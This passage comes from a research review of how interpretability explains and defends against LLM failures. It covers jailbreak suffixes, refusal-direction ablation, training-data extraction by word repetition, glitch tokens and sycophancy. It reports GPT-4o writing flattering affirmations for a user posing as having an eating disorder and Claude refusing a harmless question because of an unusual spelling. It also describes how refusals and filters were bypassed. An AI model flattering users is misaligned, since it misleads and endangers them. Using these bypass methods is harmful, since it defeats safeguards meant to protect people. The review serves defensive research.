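$$D_T = \frac{\left\langle \sum_{i\in T} Y_i,\; Y\right\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}.$$

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1, so each score is a share of the total. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the harmful request's share fell almost to zero. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 at the most informative layer. The correlation is moderate, so dominance is only part of what makes a suffix effective.

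This explanation led to a defence that, while the model runs, finds the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the formatting tokens and cuts their contributions to a tenth. On a difficult set of 1,500 attacks, the success rate fell from 60% to 9% for Gemma 2, 16% for Qwen 2.5 and 24% for Llama 3.1, while scores on two general tests fell by at most about two points. However, Ben-Tov and colleagues used suffixes made for the undefended models. An attacker who optimised new suffixes against the defence might do better, and an attack that doesn't depend on a suffix might not be affected.

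### A delayed refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Many jailbreaks are meaningful text, and some work by disguising the request. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), by Anthropic's interpretability team, traces one such case in Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which map how interpretable features inside a model influence one another and the next word. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in a puzzle. Claude wrote out the word, began giving information about making a bomb, and refused only in its next sentence.

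The graph suggested that Claude had not represented the hidden word before writing it. Separate parts of the network each promoted some of the letters without combining them. Even after Claude wrote the word, features for bombs and features for a how-to request did not combine into the "making a bomb" features that normally activate more general features for harmful requests. They combined only when Claude's own reply restated the request. By then, the need to stay grammatical and consistent favoured finishing the sentence.

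The team tested this account by activating a "making a bomb" feature as soon as the word "bomb" appeared. The harmful-request features became active, and Claude could refuse immediately. Activating more general bomb features raised the probability of refusal to only 6%. The team needed this experiment because an attribution graph shows what influenced an output but cannot show why a feature stayed inactive.

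*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) traces another jailbreak to a small group of attention heads in the middle and late layers. It attributes the jailbreak to a similar conflict between a model's original training to continue text and its later training to refuse.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Circuits Updates* (2025), examined a less disguised version of the bomb request, which Claude refused. The team expected the refusal to have the usual cause, but found no "making a bomb" features in the graph. If the verb played no part, Claude should also refuse a harmless question about detecting a bomb when it was spelled the same way. It did, and ordinary prompting confirmed that the unusual spelling made refusals more likely. The team had used the graph to find an unnecessary refusal that nobody was looking for, but they couldn't identify its cause from the graph because much of the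 influence came from parts of the computation that the features didn't capture. Neither study tests a defence against jailbreaks.

### Training a model to refuse without the direction

The defence based most directly on the refusal direction is refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) first checked whether different attacks affect the direction in the same way. In three models, GCG, handwritten jailbreaks and two automated methods that rewrite prompts all moved activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers restored the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working.

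If attacks work by suppressing the direction, developers can imitate them cheaply by removing it during training. ReFAT fine-tunes a model on harmful requests $x$ paired with refusals $y$. With probability $p$, it subtracts the refusal direction $R$ from the activations $H$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y\mid x, H-R)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y\mid x, H)\big].$$

The model must therefore learn to refuse even when its most obvious signal of harm is missing. The method recalculates $R$ every four training steps because training keeps changing the activations. It also trains on ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model stays useful. The method removes the signal only during training.

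On Llama 3 8B, ReFAT cut GCG's success rate from 27% to 13%. It also cut the success rate of PAIR, which uses a second AI model to repeatedly rewrite the request, from 30% to 12%. Ordinary refusal training on the same data left the rates at 28% and 29%. This comparison is strong because the two kinds of training differ only in whether they remove the refusal direction. Ablating the direction succeeded 53% of the time against the original model and 10% against the ReFAT version.

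Stephen Casper and colleagues had proposed a similar defence, latent adversarial training, in March 2024, three months before the refusal-direction paper. An optimiser searches for the change to the activations that most encourages harmful behaviour, and the model learns to resist that change. In Yu and colleagues' tests, latent adversarial training did better than ReFAT against GCG (9%) and worse against PAIR (21%). But it needed about ten times as many passes through the network, because it had to search for changes that ReFAT could calculate directly. The interpretability finding seems to have greatly reduced the computation this kind of defence needs, without making it far more effective.

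Some suffixes that succeeded against ReFAT made the model switch to another language or an unfamiliar style of English, unlike the instructions used to calculate the refusal direction. This supports Leo Gao's concern that partial explanations produce defences that fail on unfamiliar inputs. Yu and colleagues suggest calculating the direction from more varied text.

### Circuit breakers and deeper safety training

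*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) came out in the same month as the refusal-direction paper. Its defence grew out of earlier work on reading and controlling concepts in activations and, despite the name, did not involve tracing a circuit. It disrupts the internal states that produce harmful answers instead of strengthening refusal, so it can act after an attack has got past the refusal.

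They trained the model on two sets of text. On harmful answers, training pushes the new activations $h'$ towards a right angle with the original activations $h$. On ordinary text, it keeps the two close together:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\big(0, \cos(h, h')\big) + c_r \lVert h - h'\rVert.$$

The first term applies to the harmful text and the second to the ordinary text. Across direct requests and nine kinds of attack, average harmful compliance fell from 77% to 10% for Mistral 7B and from 38% to 4% for Llama 3 8B. A version of Mistral trained against GCG still complied 32% of the time and lost far more of its conversational ability.

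The team also tried a probe that left the model unchanged and stopped its reply when activations looked harmful. On a smaller set of attacks against Mistral, harmful compliance averaged 14% with the probe and 11% with circuit breakers, with similar rates of unnecessary refusal. Reading the activations gave much of the benefit of circuit breakers, although the attackers did not know about the probe and so could not optimise against it.

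A month later, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reported an attack with a 100% success rate against the circuit-breaker models. The attack alters the numerical vectors that represent the input, so it requires access to the model and cannot be carried out by typing into a chatbot. Zou and colleagues had recorded success rates of 16% and 10% for this type of attack, which Schwinn raised with a few simple changes. The result may not carry over to text prompts, but it shows that the original test had overestimated the defence.

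Qi and colleagues' *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) explains another weakness without relying on the refusal direction. The researchers compared models' output probabilities before and after safety training and found that the training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. An attacker who gets past those tokens, for example by writing the opening of the reply, meets little resistance. The remedy is to train on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Ben-Tov and colleagues' result fits this account, since their suffixes had most of their effect just before the first token.

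Later work extends safety further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages, which suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did between tokens 20 and 100. The model also resisted prewritten openings better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses activations more directly. When researchers reinsert the formatting tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn, the activations at those tokens clearly distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones, even late in a reply. Activations at the reply's latest word distinguish them much less well.

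### Several directions and a separate signal for harm

Averaging and subtracting can produce only one direction at each layer and position, so the original method could not show whether others would work too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others by optimisation. They looked for directions that make refusal steadily more likely when added and let harmful requests through when removed, without altering answers to harmless requests. They found whole cones of them:

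$$\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

Here the $b_i$ are perpendicular directions, and every combination of them with non-negative weights also controls refusal. Perpendicular directions can still influence one another when later layers combine them, so Wollschläger and colleagues applied a stricter test and found several directions that keep their effects when the others are intervened on. Their optimised directions also did about 40% less damage to performance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Some of the side effects seen in 2024 therefore came from an imprecise direction.

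*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) helps explain why the single-direction account worked so well. Each of the 11 types of refusal it studied, which included refusing on safety grounds and refusing because a request was unclear, had its own direction. Yet steering with any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. Features from sparse autoencoders suggest that the types share a common core, with additional features that affect how the refusal is worded.

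*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes a more basic correction to what the refusal direction means by separating a model's assessment of harm from its decision to refuse. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, the paper found the assessment at the instruction and the decision at the formatting tokens after it. Steering along the harmfulness direction makes a model treat harmless requests as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's assessment of harm.

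Zhao and colleagues report jailbreaks that prevent a model from refusing but leave its recognition of harm intact. They used the model's harmfulness signal to build a guard that performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. Distinguishing harmfulness from refusal therefore has practical value, because a monitor that checked only for refusal would miss these attacks.

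Different jailbreaks may also interfere with different signals. *HARC* (2026) compares how three attacks affect the harmfulness and refusal signals in a layer where the two are distinct. A role-play attack suppressed refusal but not harmfulness. PAIR suppressed harmfulness while activating refusal, and an attack disguised as programming suppressed both. The harmfulness signal returned during the reply, too late to change its course. The proposed defence links the directions for harmfulness and refusal so that a model is less likely to comply when its harmfulness signal is active.

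The result for PAIR seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that PAIR suppressed the refusal direction. But they calculated that direction by comparing harmful and harmless prompts, so it probably mixed the two signals.

It is still unclear how much jailbreaks have in common. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that a direction taken from one class of jailbreak could weaken attacks from quite different classes, which suggests a shared mechanism. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues examined 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 attack methods and found that interventions based on non-linear probes worked more reliably than those based on linear ones. A single direction may capture what many attacks share but miss much of what makes each one succeed.

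### Spreading refusal across the model

Having several refusal directions does not make a model robust. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) removed only the original average-difference direction from four models, and attacks became far more successful because the other directions did not compensate. The researchers therefore trained models to develop backup refusal directions.

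Their method finds a direction whose removal disables refusal, removes it along with all those found earlier, and trains the model to refuse without them. It repeats this ten times. In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions from the finished model raised harmful compliance from 0% to 1%. When the researchers trained another version by removing only the newest direction each time, the figure was 97%. Removing the earlier directions as well during training evidently made the backups independent.

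They compared the method with other defences on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows averages across six attacks, three of which they optimised against each defended model. The last column averages results on ordinary requests and on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Training | Uses the refusal direction | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
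| No added defence | No | 28.4% | 95.4% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | No | 11.1% | 77.8% |
| Disturbing the input vectors | No | 4.5% | 70.5% |
| Removing one direction (DeepRefusal) | Yes | 3.3% | 76.9% |
| Latent adversarial training | No | 2.1% | 77.6% |
| Removing all directions found so far | Yes | 1.6% | 88.5% |

DeepRefusal is a later method related to ReFAT. Coalson and Hong left out ReFAT because it had no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its results.

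The difference in successful attacks between their method and latent adversarial training was not statistically significant. Their method's clearer advantage was that its models answered more harmless requests. Using the refusal direction therefore helped balance safety and usefulness, although latent adversarial training blocked attacks almost as well without it. Their method was also weaker against an attack that scrambles a request's wording, which succeeded 21.5% of the time against Gemma 2 9B with their method but never after latent adversarial training.

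The method works, but its makers may not fully understand it. Only the first five of the ten directions were noticeably active on harmful prompts, and the model still refused after all ten were removed. Coalson and Hong suspect that in later rounds the model learned non-linear ways of refusing that their search cannot detect.

Neither Yu and colleagues nor Coalson and Hong compared their training with an important alternative, a separate filter that reads prompts and replies. Such filters cost more to run and can also be fooled, but they require no changes to the model. The results also come from experiments on fairly small open models, not from a commercial chatbot under sustained attack.

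### What the finding gave attackers

Arditi and colleagues first used the refusal direction to make a jailbreak. Anyone with a model's weights can permanently remove the direction, which the researchers estimated would cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. Unlike earlier ways of removing refusals, this requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers.

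The edited models scored almost the same as before on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but worse on TruthfulQA. An edited Qwen 7B complied with 79% of 159 harmful requests. An edited Llama 2 7B complied with 23% of them with its standard system prompt and 80% without it, and anyone running a downloaded model can leave the prompt out.

Arditi and colleagues argue that publishing the method did not substantially change the risk, since people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. This is a reasonable defence, but a cheaper and simpler method still makes it possible for more people to misuse models.

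Later research has also served both attack and defense. Ben-Tov and colleagues used their account of suffixes both to strengthen GCG and to block it. Without extra computation, the strengthened attack raised the average share of requests on which a suffix worked from 11% to 21% for Gemma 2 and from 2% to 9% for Llama 3.1. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* describes a search for small sets of sparse autoencoder features whose removal turns refusal into compliance. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) still used the average-difference method to control refusals in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

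Whether this research does more good than harm depends on who controls the weights. Users of a hosted chatbot can't edit its activations, while its developer can use the findings to train or monitor it. With an open model, anyone who downloads it can try to undo its defences. ReFAT trains models so that removing a single direction is much less likely to disable their refusals, but Yu and colleagues did not test it against attackers who retrain the model. Arditi and colleagues hoped that showing how easily refusals can be removed would inform decisions about releasing weights. A developer making that decision should therefore assess what the model could do without its refusals.

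## Repeated words and untrained tokens

Language models also fail on some inputs much simpler than adversarial suffixes, which come from a deliberate search. When researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, it stopped repeating the word and output text from its training data. Other models mishandled odd strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", which have their own entries in the vocabulary. Researchers have traced both failures to particular vectors and neurons, more completely than they have traced most jailbreaks.

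### A repeated word that released training data

Language models memorise some of their training text, which can include private information. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested how much of this text they could extract from ChatGPT. When they prompted it with random snippets of text, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to 50-token passages that also appeared in a nine-terabyte collection of web text. They then asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever, and it did so several hundred times before it began writing other text. Much of this was nonsense, but some of it matched the web text word for word. For $200, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details and found memorised ones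 in 16.9% of them.

In these tests, only words that form a single token worked as triggers, and repeating "company" produced training text 164 times as often as repeating "know". In a related OpenAI model, the probability of repeating a single-token word again fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repeats. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% after several thousand repeats.

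Nasr and colleagues could not explain this. They guessed that a long run of one token acts like the marker that separates documents during training, which makes a model ignore the text before it. As evidence, they showed that repeated tokens in the open model LLaMA 7B came to resemble its start-of-text marker in the last attention layer. However, LLaMA 7B drifted from the repeated word without outputting training text.

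OpenAI responded to the fault before its mechanism had been explained. The researchers reported the fault on 30 August 2023 and published 90 days later. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), an account by two security researchers at Dropbox, reports that by then OpenAI had begun blocking prompts that repeated a single token many times. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT also flagged such requests as a violation of its terms. Breitenbach and Wood found gaps in the filter that still let them extract training data from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported the gaps in January 2024, and OpenAI widened the filter five days later. An explanation of the mechanism was published more than a year later.

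### How repetition imitates the start of a text

An attention head divides its attention among the current token and earlier ones. The shares must add up to 1 even when none of those tokens is useful, so models give much of the spare attention to the first token, which adds little to the result. This token is called an attention sink, and models need it to write fluently.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains how LLaMA 2 creates its attention sink. Heads in the first attention layer attend to tokens other than the current one when they can. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, while later tokens pick up information from their neighbours. In the next layer, a "sink neuron" responds to this difference and adds very large numbers to the first token's vector, which makes later layers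 attend to it heavily.

This machinery detects a token that has met nothing but itself, and a long run of one token looks almost the same. Suppose $k$ ordinary tokens precede $n$ copies of one token. Let $v$ be the vector each copy contributes, $v_j$ the vectors of the ordinary tokens, and $\alpha_j$ the attention that the last copy pays to them. The difference between its attention output and that of the same token alone is

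$$\Big\lVert \sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j v_j + \Big(1-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\Big)v - v\Big\rVert = \Big\lVert \sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j (v_j - v)\Big\rVert \le \frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

Here $r$ is the length of the longest vector and $\delta$ limits how unevenly a head can spread its attention. Only $n$ grows, so the difference shrinks towards zero. If a head spread its attention evenly, ten ordinary tokens would get half of it if ten copies followed them, but only about 1% if 1,000 did. Information about position does not prevent this, because it affects how much attention a token gets but not the vector the token contributes. Yona and colleagues prove that the same limit holds after any number of layers.

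Researchers identified the sink neurons as the ones that added most to the first token's vector, then set them to zero. The large values shrank at both the first token and the repeated tokens, which is causal evidence that the same neurons produce them in both places.

| Model | Repeats needed to create a sink | Layer (counting from 0) | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | 450 | 2 | 7003 |
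| LLaMA 2 7B | 1,000 | 1 | 7890, 10411 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 1 | 7310, 8572 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 1 | 198, 2427 |

Parts of the account apply less widely than the table suggests. LLaMA 2 was the only model in which the researchers saw the first attention layer behave as described, and even there, repeating some tokens, such as "bit" and "dust", did not create sinks.

They also don't know why a misplaced sink makes a model recite its training data, which is the question that matters for privacy. In their example of a leak, the open model Pythia 12B paraphrased a web page from its training data. A paraphrase is weaker evidence than the exact 50-token matches Nasr and colleagues required. ChatGPT's leak may have had the same cause, but they could not examine its weights, and nobody has shown this publicly.

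### A patch for one neuron

The explanation led to a small patch. In LLaMA 2, it copies the value of neuron 7890 from the second token, where there is normally no sink, to every later position in the prompt. The first token keeps its sink. While the model writes its reply, the patch prevents new sinks from forming.

The patch barely changed general performance. LLaMA 2's scores on five standard tests moved by between −0.2 and +1.0 points. Mistral lost 0.5 to 1.1 points on each test, and the largest drop was 1.8 points, for LLaMA 1 on TruthfulQA. Yona and colleagues show the patch's benefit with sample outputs and don't report how often patched and unpatched models drift, so they measured its effect on general performance better than its effect on the fault.

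A filter for repeated words is easier to build, but it would miss some inputs that the researchers found by studying the mechanism. Different heads in LLaMA 2 handle different groups of tokens, and varied tokens from one group could create sinks without any exact repetition. Leo Gao expects real understanding to produce this kind of prediction. The finding also gives attackers a new idea, as the work on refusal did. The researchers did not measure how often these inputs cause a leak, and they don't report that any product uses the patch.

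The original fault seems rare in at least one newer model. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b passed 254 of 256 repeated-token tests. The result does not show whether the model's design or its training explains the high pass rate. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes other uses of attention sinks. Attackers can place hidden triggers at sink positions, and defenders can monitor attention to sinks during fine-tuning to stop a model learning harmful behaviour.

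### Vocabulary entries that hardly occurred in training

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Cooper and Watkins, 2023) described a set of tokens, now called glitch tokens, that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. Responses included insults. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3 give varying answers at a setting that should always produce the same one.

Untrained tokens exist because developers build a model's vocabulary before they train the model, often using different text for each. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together. A username that appears on many pages can get its own token this way. If those pages are missing from the model's training data, the model learns almost nothing about that token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several long tokens in the code model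 StarCoder2 to a single document that repeated a very long variable name.

Land and Bartolo find untrained tokens by examining a model's weights. Most models have one set of vectors for input tokens and another for predicting the next token. Gradient updates change a token's input vector only when that token appears, but many training methods also shrink weights slightly at each step. Rare tokens therefore tend to have short input vectors, so length alone can identify them.

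Other models use the same vectors for both jobs. Training then changes every vector at every step, and it pushes tokens that are never the right answer in a common direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens known to be unused, call the result $u$, and score each token's vector $E_i$ by its cosine distance from it:

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{E_i\cdot u}{\lVert E_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}.$$

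A low score suggests that a token may be untrained. The researchers then test the lowest-scoring 2% of the vocabulary with prompts that would make the model repeat any ordinary token. They count a token as confirmed untrained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

Land and Bartolo could check their scores unusually well on the open model OLMo because its training data is public. The scores closely tracked how often each token appeared in that data. When they tested almost the whole vocabulary, they found 191 faulty tokens, more than nine in ten of which were already on their 2% shortlist.

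| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B (GPT-2's tokenizer) | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B (GPT-NeoX's tokenizer) | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |

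Tokens can go untrained when a model learns from different data than its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The best evidence for this explanation comes from models that share a tokenizer. GPT-NeoX was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer and has 10 confirmed untrained tokens, while OLMo reused that tokenizer with other data and has 178. GPT-J and the GPT-2 models also share a tokenizer, but SolidGoldMagikarp is confirmed as untrained only in GPT-J.

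Developers can prevent much of this. Land and Bartolo advise them to build the tokenizer from text that resembles the training data, process both in the same way, and check that the tokenizer can produce every entry in its vocabulary. They also recommend looking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, before the full one. They found an error with HTML tags in Google's Gemma by examining the tokenizer, without looking inside the model, and the Gemma team corrected it after they reported it.

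### Glitch tokens in 2025 and 2026

Newer models still have glitch tokens. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it answered with a Malayalam word. Finke found the string by studying the weights of gpt-oss, an open model that uses the same tokenizer. About 936 of gpt-oss's tokens had very short vectors. Most of these were reserved tokens and bytes that normal text does not use.

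But many odd phrases from Chinese spam sites, and some in languages such as Abkhaz and Thai, had unusually long vectors, which Finke could not fully explain. A commenter pointed out that several things affect a vector's length, and that the argument from shrinking weights assumes facts about OpenAI's training. A short vector is still a warning sign, but a token with a long vector isn't necessarily safe.

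*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and classed 12 to 20% of their tokens as glitches. It counted a token as a glitch if a model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. A model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters, so these percentages do not mean the problem has grown since 2024.

Text that would normally become a glitch token can instead be split into shorter, well-trained tokens. Deleting the rules that create glitch tokens did more harm than good, because the tokenizer uses some glitch tokens to build other tokens, such as "Infrastructure" from "rastructure". GlitchPatch instead tries several ways of splitting each glitch token and stores the best one in a lookup table.

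The lookup table repaired 85% of the glitch tokens on average. A small trained addition to the model repaired 71%, editing the tokens' vectors repaired 58%, and correcting activations repaired 25%. The comparison comes from the paper that proposed the lookup table, but the margins are large, and the table doesn't affect other tokens. Knowing the cause was useful here, and the most effective fix was outside the model.

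### Why these explanations came out so complete

In both cases, a short input reliably produced the fault, so researchers could rerun it and change one thing at a time. The cause was also close to the input, in the vocabulary vectors or the first few layers, so they had little earlier computation to trace. They could also check the explanation independently, using a proof for repeated tokens and training counts for glitch tokens.

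Most failures that worry developers lack these advantages. Flattery, for example, depends on the meaning of a conversation rather than on any single token. The repetition study's findings are also less certain beyond the early layers, on the question of why the model outputs memorised text. Its success is therefore weak evidence that similar methods will explain failures spread across a whole network.

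A narrow, repeatable fault may not need an internal explanation. In July 2026, the blog Austin's Nerdy Things investigated why Claude Opus 5 sometimes answered a message of three dashes with a complete story or essay (*I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*). Tang and colleagues cite a related fault as a glitch token, but *Opus 5 Glitch Text* attributes that fault to Claude continuing what looks like an unfinished prompt.

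The blogger had Claude run nearly 1,400 test calls. In Markdown, a common formatting language, the symbols that begin a heading or divide a document triggered the fault, but an equivalent HTML tag did not. When a message ended in the word "post", some replies began with "_id", extending the user's last word. This ruled out the theory that hidden formatting had leaked into the reply.

Without a system prompt, Claude wrote a document in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts. Adding "You are a helpful assistant" hardly helped, but with a line telling Claude that it was chatting with a user, it wrote a document in none of 24 attempts. The samples are small and don't show what happens inside Claude, but a developer who sees this fault can try the one-line fix straight away.

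## Sycophancy and shifts in a chatbot's character

A chatbot's default manner comes largely from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That manner can change with an update or during a long conversation. These changes are harder to study than faulty tokens because no single input triggers them and people disagree about how agreeable a chatbot should be.

### OpenAI's diagnosis of GPT-4o

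Some of GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave and has a section on avoiding sycophancy.

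OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to relying too much on short-term feedback when adjusting the model's default personality. Its second account, on 2 May, described a combination of changes involving the new reward based on users' ratings, fresher data, and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

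The trial with a small number of users measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the new training reward used the same kind of feedback, so a model that had learned to earn approval would tend to pass. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains more generally that a model can score better by exploiting the quirks of its raters, without giving better answers. Expert testers might have caught the problem, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style.

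OpenAI did not rely on interpretability to diagnose or fix GPT-4o's sycophancy. The company promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Outside researchers can't examine GPT-4o's activations, so they study the internal causes of sycophancy in open models.

A defence against flattery could also remove something people value. When OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users begged the company to keep "the only model that still feels human", according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*.

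### A direction from a written description

In July 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues published a method for finding persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. They cited episodes like GPT-4o's as a reason for developing it. The method requires only a written description of the trait.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute a vector for a trait. A language model answers questions likely to bring out the trait, once with instructions to show it and once with instructions to do the opposite. Another model discards answers that don't fit their instructions. Researchers then run the model they want to study on both sets of answers, average its activations over the answer tokens in each set, and subtract one average from the other, as in the search for the refusal direction. Because AI systems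 write the examples, a developer could prepare vectors for many traits before training.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the procedure finds no usable direction for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model can work instead. The audit describes persona vectors as more like a map of what training has encouraged or suppressed than a set of sliders.

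Chen and colleagues used the vectors to get a warning before a model replies. They measured how far the activation at the end of the prompt lay along each vector. A high value for sycophancy suggests that the conversation so far is moving the model towards a flattering answer. Like a linear probe, this method takes little enough compute to run on every message.

A developer can also subtract the vector while the model runs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents this as a possible way to suppress traits introduced by fine-tuning. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tried subtraction on Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Scores for sycophancy and hallucination fell below 6% on every model. Replies stayed coherent except when subtracting the hallucination vector from Llama, which cut its coherence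 score to 40%. However, these unmodified models had shown the traits at rates of only 4 to 34% before subtraction, so the test was easier than repairing a model that training had made sycophantic.

As Tang and colleagues explain, Chen and Arditi recommend using the vectors during training instead because this preserves accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

### Steering towards a trait during training

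In preventative steering, the recommended method, developers add the sycophancy vector to a model's activations while fine-tuning it on data that might make it sycophantic. They remove the vector before anyone uses the model.

A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose the model's activations start with a component of 1 along the vector, and flattering training examples fit best when that component is 4. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply the missing 3. If researchers add 3 themselves, training has no need to change the weights in this direction. If they add 5, the total is 6, so training reduces the weights' contribution by 2. Once the researchers remove the vector, the component is −1, and the model is less sycophantic than before training.

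Grant and colleagues looked for this effect in Qwen2.5 7B, mostly with a vector for an "evil" persona. They calculated which way training would move each activation $h$ to reduce the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the model's prediction error, and compared that with the vector $v$:

$$C = \cos\!\left(-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h},\, v\right).$$

A positive $C$ means that training strengthens the trait. Its average was 0.0122 without the added vector and −0.0214 with it, so steering reversed training's effect on the trait. After training, the defended model's own activations lay lower along the vector than the original model's, as the example predicts.

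The researchers then controlled the push directly, without adding a vector, and found that its direction affects what a model learns. When they forced it downward during training on evil answers, the model scored 0.5 out of 100 for evil, compared with 90 after ordinary training. When they forced it upward during training on harmless data, the model scored 97.7.

But it is only part of the explanation. When the researchers removed the push along the vector completely, undefended training still produced a score of 89.6. The explanation fits sycophancy especially poorly, because training on sycophantic answers pushed slightly against the sycophancy vector from the start, yet the undefended model still reached a sycophancy score of 94.1.

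A common alternative explanation is that the vector accounts for the trait in advance, so the weights have less left to learn. In that case the model should predict the training text better with the vector than without it. If $\epsilon$ is the multiple of the vector added at every token, the loss changes with it as

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \nabla_{h_t}\mathcal{L}\cdot v.$$

The loss therefore stops falling where the combined push along the vector changes direction, at a strength of about 0.75 for the evil vector. The defence kept improving well beyond that strength, with the evil score falling from 63.3 at strength 1 to 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9, even though the model's predictions during training were getting worse. Going past 0.75 corresponds to adding more than 3 in the simplified example.

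Strong steering also blocks things a developer may want the model to learn. In one test, every evil training answer was in capital letters, a harmless habit that a precise defence would not block. At steering strength 2, about 51% of the model's output was in capitals, compared with 99% without a defence.

### Asking for the trait in a prompt

Inoculation prompting does something similar without touching the activations. During fine-tuning, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and afterwards they leave it out. This makes it a natural baseline for preventative steering. Grant and colleagues tried both methods on Qwen2.5 7B with sycophantic training answers:

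| Defence during training | Sycophancy score afterwards (0–100) |
|---|---|
| None | 94.1 |
| Sycophancy vector, strength 1.5 | 56.2 |
| Evil vector, strength 5 | 59.2 |
| Three inoculation prompts, chosen at random | 41.1 |
| One fixed inoculation prompt (average of nine) | 5.6 |

The table doesn't compare the methods at equal strength, and a stronger sycophancy vector might work better. A single fixed prompt can also block harmless habits, as strong steering does. Still, the method that needed the fewest resources nearly prevented the problem.

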